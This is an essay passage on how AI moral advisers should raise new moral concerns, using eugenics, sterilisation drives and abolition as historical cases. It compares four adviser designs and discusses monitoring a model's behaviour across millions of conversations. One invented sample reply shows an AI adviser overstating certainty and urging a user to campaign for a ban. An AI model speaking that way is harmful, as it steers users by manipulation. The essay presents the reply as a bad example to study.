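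These last protections matter because a rule against coercion would not have stopped recovered memory therapy, as effective altruists noted in their debate about moral fads. It also would not have stopped doctors from talking patients into lobotomies. A stated test would have had a better chance of working. Therapists could have promised to stop if patients' memories repeatedly failed to match school and hospital records, as Michelle Smith's did.

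### When caution has victims

If the claim is true, delay harms everyone who would have benefited from earlier action. Coria says that Ehrlich did nothing wrong given what he believed, because if famine really had threatened humanity, mass sterilisation would have been the only way to prevent it. She adds that he took his case to governments, which is what citizens are supposed to do.

Her argument fails even if we accept Ehrlich's forecast. He wrote in 1969 that most of the people who would die in the coming catastrophe "have already been born". Sterilising their parents could not save them, and could at most have meant fewer people to feed later. By 1976, new crops had substantially raised India's harvests. The Indian government also adopted the drive while it was holding opponents in jail and censoring newspapers. When voters could consider the policy, they voted the government out.

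The population movement's voluntary work is a better defence of it. In *Matthew Connelly*, a review of *Fatal Misconception*, Nicholas Kristof calls the book an important corrective but says people are far better off because of family planners. He compares the book to a history of medicine that dwells on doctors who bled and infected their patients. Contraception has given many women control over their lives, and anyone who rejected it because of the sterilisation camps would have made a bad mistake. This supports offering contraception freely, which governments could have done without the quotas.

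Abolition is the hardest case for anyone who prefers mild, voluntary remedies. Slaveholders did not consent to it, so a voluntary pilot would have left nearly everyone enslaved. Even Britain's cautious version harmed people, because the 1833 law made most freed people in the colonies keep working for their former owners as "apprentices", largely unpaid, until 1838.

The protections can allow for abolition because slavery was itself coercion, so a firm limit on what people may do to one another applies first to the slaveholder. Forcing someone to release a captive is different from forcing surgery on a person who holds nobody captive. Ehrlich would have disputed this distinction, since he compared having as many babies as one wants to throwing garbage into a neighbour's yard. But people could see a slaveholder's victims, while the harm from one more child in Bihar depended on a forecast. The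 case for force is stronger when someone is harming others more directly and the evidence is surer.

The dog owner's case is somewhere between these. If the claim is true, the owner is harming an animal that can't leave the house, and the law already forbids some cruelty to pets. That would justify more than a polite request. While the evidence is doubtful, the owner can start paying for midday visits this week and support a trial in one city. If the adviser is right, waiting for the trial will mean another year alone for dogs everywhere else.

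## How an AI adviser should raise a new moral concern

So far the dog owner alone has separated the adviser's claim into parts and worked out how sure to be of each. The developer could save owners much of that work by building an adviser that does it itself. Philosophers were designing artificial moral advisers before chatbots became common, and they disagree mostly about whether such a system should give people answers.

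### Four designs

*The Artificial Moral Advisor* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) describes software that gives moral verdicts. The paper argues that people often fall short of their own values because they lack time or information. For example, a shopper who cares about hens wants free-range eggs but can't investigate every farm. The software would ask what the shopper values, gather the facts and recommend whatever fits those values best. Each verdict would therefore be conditional on the user's principles. Moral experts would set limits, such as a ban on advising users to kill or steal. Users could refuse the advice, and a surprising verdict might make them rethink a principle. Giubilini and Savulescu hope the software could become an adviser "and perhaps even persuader".

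Lara and Deckers (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, object that this leaves the user little to do except accept or reject the result. Once people have entered their values, they may never question them again, especially if the system seems reliable. In their own design, the user answers first and the system then asks questions. It points out unclear words, gaps in the logic, premises that the evidence contradicts, and conclusions that depart sharply from common sense. It could also warn users that they are short of sleep. The user makes the final decision and should reason better even when the system is off.

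However, a question can be a disguised command. *Rage against the authority machines* (Landes, Voinea and Uszkai, 2024) gives the example "are you sure you want to order steak instead of vegan pizza?" The paper distinguishes between relying on a friend who tells you it is raining and seeing the rain for yourself when the friend points at the window. It argues that AI advisers should work in the second way, as "inspiration machines", because people who understand why something is wrong can also judge new cases. Users would have to take such a machine seriously enough to think about its output, but not so seriously that they just obey. That may be hard, given the experiments in which people followed an AI's moral advice whether or not it came with reasons.

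The fourth design is meant to explain a disagreement without settling it. *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* (Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype called CONSIDER, built for disputes over issues such as abortion and immigration. The user states a view and corrects the system's summary of it. Before the argument starts, a separate AI agent writes a profile of an opponent, so that the user's wording can't gradually soften the opposition. Another agent argues from that profile and tries to find out whether the two sides disagree about facts or values.

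Hohnen-Ford and colleagues don't count it as a success when a user's view becomes more moderate, because someone who moves from 7 to 4 on a scale after talking to an AI may have reconsidered or may just be tired. Sixteen experts tried the prototype in February 2026, but no one has yet tested its effects on users. The prototype also can't look up evidence, which is a serious limitation when a claim depends on facts.

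In the Socratic design and in CONSIDER, the user speaks first, so neither is meant to raise a concern that the user has never thought of. Lara and Deckers doubted that a computer could do this. They imagined a man on an island who finds unknown animals that look like mussels and cooks them. They argued that a machine would lack the emotional sensitivity to notice that the animals might be profoundly different from mussels. Today's language models can easily point out that an unfamiliar animal might feel pain, whether or not the models feel anything themselves, so developers now must decide when a model should raise such a possibility.

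### Limits of any moral adviser

An adviser that follows each user's values is unlikely to raise a concern those values don't already cover. Leuenberger (2025), in *Against Personalized AI Moral Advisors*, opposes personalised advisers partly for this reason. According to Hohnen-Ford and colleagues, she argues that such advisers extend a person's existing commitments too conservatively and leave less room for moral development. She prefers a general adviser that shows people competing views. But if everyone uses the same one, they all hear the same selection of views, and their judgments become less independent.

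Queloz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of AI Moral Advisors*, argues that both kinds have fundamental limits because moral truths don't form a tidy system, as facts about geography do. A model that has learned that Paris is west of Prague can work out that Prague is east of Paris, and can fill many gaps in its knowledge this way. It can't fill gaps in its moral knowledge as safely, because values such as honesty and kindness can conflict. The outweighed value still matters, which is why people can regret something they were right to do.

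This matters for new moral claims because an adviser will often reach them by extending old ones. For example, it might reason that if it is wrong to make dogs suffer, it must be wrong to make insects suffer too. On Queloz's view, that inference needs more checking than one about geography. He also argues that even after an adviser has weighed every consideration, the user alone must decide whether to act on the result.

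An adviser built on utilitarianism would settle such conflicts by comparing total well-being, but it would be giving millions of people a disputed view, perhaps without telling them. *Limitations of Computational Morality* warns that developers seldom make such assumptions explicit, and cites a finding that some versions of ChatGPT gave rather utilitarian answers.

### The same designs in 1925

Each design looks different if we imagine it in 1925, after training on textbooks that repeated Goddard's claims about hereditary feeble-mindedness.

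The expert adviser would have told anyone who wanted to reduce suffering and save public money that they should support sterilisation given those aims. A rule against killing and stealing would not have prevented this advice, and a panel of respected moral experts might have included eugenicists. Giubilini and Savulescu also suggest that people could choose a version that follows Catholic teaching. That version would probably have opposed the sterilisation laws and so preserved some dissent, though mainly among people who already dissented.

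The Socratic adviser could have done more harm than its modest manner suggests. One of its jobs is to challenge judgments with a false factual basis, and in 1925 it would have thought that the sceptics had the false one. It would have answered a user's doubts about heredity with Goddard's family trees. It could also have misled people without a single false statement, through its choice of questions:

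- "What happens to children whose parents can't look after them?"
- "How much does the state spend on institutions?"
- "How did the researchers decide who was feeble-minded?"
- "What would you say to a woman who refused the operation?"

All four are fair questions, but the first two lead towards the law and the last two away from it. Users who heard only the first two might have felt they had reached the conclusion on their own, which could make the error harder to correct. People who had simply trusted Goddard had a reason to reconsider when scholars discredited his work, but people who thought they had worked it out themselves might not have realized that the news affected their view.

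An inspiration machine has the same weakness, since thinking for yourself does little to protect you from bad data. It would have helped users by making them understand that the eugenic argument depended on a single gene causing feeble-mindedness. They would then have known what to reconsider when Penrose found many causes.

CONSIDER would probably have been best at testing the moral principle. A supporter of sterilisation would have had to answer an opponent who thought the state had no right to operate on people by force, however accurate the family trees were. But its designers told it to probe evidence, not necessarily to dispute it, so it might have left Goddard's data undisputed. A model biased towards eugenics might also have invented a weak opponent who raised religious objections but none of Heron's criticisms of the data.

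None of the four designs could make up for an adviser being wrong about the facts, but an adviser that showed its evidence and premises would have made the error easier for other people to find.

### One concern, raised in two ways

A woman who keeps hens asks an AI adviser to compare two feeds, one of which contains farmed fly larvae. The adviser could reply like this:

> Please don't buy the larvae feed. Insect farming is an atrocity. Farms boil and shred billions of feeling creatures, and every bag you buy pays for more. Science has shown that insects feel pain, and our grandchildren will be horrified that we allowed this. Tell your friends, and write to your representative today to demand a ban.

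Or it could reply like this:

> Both feeds will suit your hens, and the larvae feed is slightly cheaper. You may also want to know that I think there is about a 25 per cent chance that the larvae can suffer. If they can, I think it is 80 per cent likely that normal farming causes them serious suffering. Whether that would make the farming wrong is a moral question, and I am about 70 per cent confident that it would, because I think severe pain matters whoever feels it. Multiplying these figures gives about a 14 per cent chance that this is a serious wrong. The best counterargument is that larvae have simple nervous systems and may react to injury without feeling anything. Insect feed can also replace fishmeal, so avoiding it might mean that more fish die. I would be less worried if larvae in experiments never gave up food to avoid injury, and more worried if painkillers changed how injured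 larvae behave. None of this shows that a ban would be a good idea. If it concerns you, you could ask the maker how it kills the larvae, or try the other feed for a month.

The percentages are invented, but they separate the factual claim from the moral principle. The first reply combines the two in the word "atrocity", and its call for a ban is worded as if it followed from both. With the second reply, the hen keeper can disagree with one part at a time. If she thinks the chance that larvae can suffer is only 2 per cent, the 14 per cent falls to about 1 per cent, and she can reasonably ignore the concern. At 14 per cent, it may be worth spending a little more on feed, since so many larvae are involved, but the adviser is not justified in telling her that she is paying for an atrocity.

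The second reply has problems too. Its figures look more exact than they are. A developer can test a model's 25 per cent estimates by checking whether about a quarter of those factual claims turn out to be true, but no experiment can test the 70 per cent for the moral principle. The adviser also chose the opposing case itself and may have missed a better one. The reply is long, so a busy person might skim it and remember only the claim that larvae suffer.

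A fair tone might persuade more people than an urgent one. GPT-4o promoted conspiracy theories less effectively when it had to be accurate, but a careful message could still lead people to trust a weak claim more than the evidence supports. The developer could show the fair version to one random group of users and the urgent version to another, then ask both groups a month later how likely they think it is that larvae suffer. The better version would leave people's beliefs closer to the evidence, even if the other changed more minds.

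### What the developers' principles cover

OpenAI revised its published principles in October 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. They are now based on five values, including honesty and transparency, and human agency. The foundation is faithfulness to human intent, meaning that models should serve what people value and ordinarily treat their instructions as the clearest sign of it. A model that answered a question about hen feed by campaigning for a moral cause would not fit this principle well. The 2025 versions had more specific rules about persuasion. Models were never to steer users in pursuit of their own agenda, and selective emphasis counted as steering.

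Anthropic asks Claude to express as much confidence as the evidence supports and to influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument. It also tells Claude to be wary of promoting its own views, to encourage independent thinking and to be willing to make the strongest case for positions it doesn't hold. The first reply about larvae would break both companies' principles, and the second would come much closer to following them.

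Anthropic says more about scale. Besides warning about nudging so many people, it notes in its guidance that all copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes. But it mainly relies on Claude to show restraint in each conversation. Neither company appears to say in its principles who should examine a new moral claim before a model raises it with millions of people, or how outsiders would find out that the model had started raising it.

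Better principles might not be enough. MINT Research's *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* summarises a 2025 article by Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov, who examine three ways of giving a model values: crowdsourcing, training on human ratings and training on written principles. They argue that where people reasonably disagree, none of these methods gives us enough reason to believe a model's controversial moral outputs or makes them politically legitimate. If they are right, the dog adviser could follow its developer's principles perfectly and still have no mandate to start a movement.

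### Watching the whole model

Someone who reads only a few of an AI adviser's conversations can miss a moral campaign. Suppose a hundred million users each have ten conversations a week with the adviser, and it brings up insect farming in one conversation in a thousand. It would raise the subject in a million conversations a week, but a reviewer who read 500 conversations at random would have a 61 per cent chance of finding no mention of it. A reviewer who read 5,000 would have less than a 1 per cent chance of finding none, but each mention might still look harmless.

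The developer needs to track how often the model raises each moral concern without being asked, how confident it is, and whether either figure jumps when a new version comes out. Software can record these figures, and the developer can publish them without publishing anyone's conversations. If a concern suddenly becomes common, the developer should find out whether the model learned something new or a change in training made it more insistent.

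Outsiders also need to check, because the developer may have interests of its own. Erler and Müller (2023), in *AI as IA*, warn that a company could program an adviser to nudge users towards choices that benefit the company or its partners. A firm that sells soya feed, for example, might welcome a campaign against larvae. They suggest a certification process for moral advisers and a detailed justification for every recommendation. These would help with individual replies, but a million well-justified replies could still add up to a crusade. In a later commentary, *Dropping Anchor in Rough Seas* (2025), Queloz goes further and asks that the public be able to contest the norms an adviser applies.

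The choice of reviewers matters a great deal, because a panel of leading experts on heredity in 1925 could easily have included Davenport and Laughlin. A better panel for the larvae claim would include an insect farmer, an advocate for the insects and a statistician from another field assigned to look for flaws in the data. The panel should also include people who had formed their views before the adviser raised the subject.

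Review can also suppress a true discovery. If an adviser in 1787 had needed permission to mention the slave trade, a panel of merchants and planters could have refused to give it. To reduce this danger, the amount of scrutiny could depend on how hard the adviser pushes a concern. The adviser could answer direct questions about insect farming without special review. Before it volunteered the concern to millions of people, its developer would have to publish the evidence and how many people it expected the adviser to reach. Reviewers could publish objections but could not stop the adviser from raising the concern. The adviser would not urge people to support a law unless they had asked for help with a campaign.

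### Silence also steers

An adviser that says nothing about a common practice helps to keep it respectable. In 1788, an AI adviser could have compared sugar prices for millions of households without mentioning that enslaved people grew the sugar. Its users would have gone on thinking there was nothing to discuss. A developer that tells its model to avoid controversy is therefore making a moral choice for all its users. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's principles listed a refusal to engage with controversial topics as another form of steering.

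That is a good argument against total silence, but it doesn't justify a campaign. People who heard nothing from their adviser could still have heard from Clarkson or read Equiano. If the adviser had campaigned, anyone who disagreed would have had to compete with it in every household. If people come to get most of their information from AI, they will be less likely to hear elsewhere what it leaves out, and the case for speaking up will be stronger.

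Often the adviser can mention the relevant fact and leave the moral judgment to the user. Most people who bought sugar in 1788 and later learned what happened on the plantations could fairly have complained if their adviser had kept it from them. A sentence about it would have been enough when they asked about sugar, and the adviser could have said more if they wanted to know. The fact about larvae is much less certain, but a sentence that mentions it and states the uncertainty would burden the hen keeper very little.

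The same rule should apply when the public is already alarmed. In 1985, an adviser should have told a parent who feared satanic abuse at nurseries that investigators had dug for tunnels at the McMartin preschool and found none. An adviser that spoke up only about neglected wrongs would have had nothing to tell that parent.

A developer could also publish a yearly list of the moral concerns its model rates as most neglected, with the evidence, the model's confidence and the best counterarguments for each. Insect farmers and animal campaigners, for example, could then argue about farmed larvae in public, where each side would have to answer the other.
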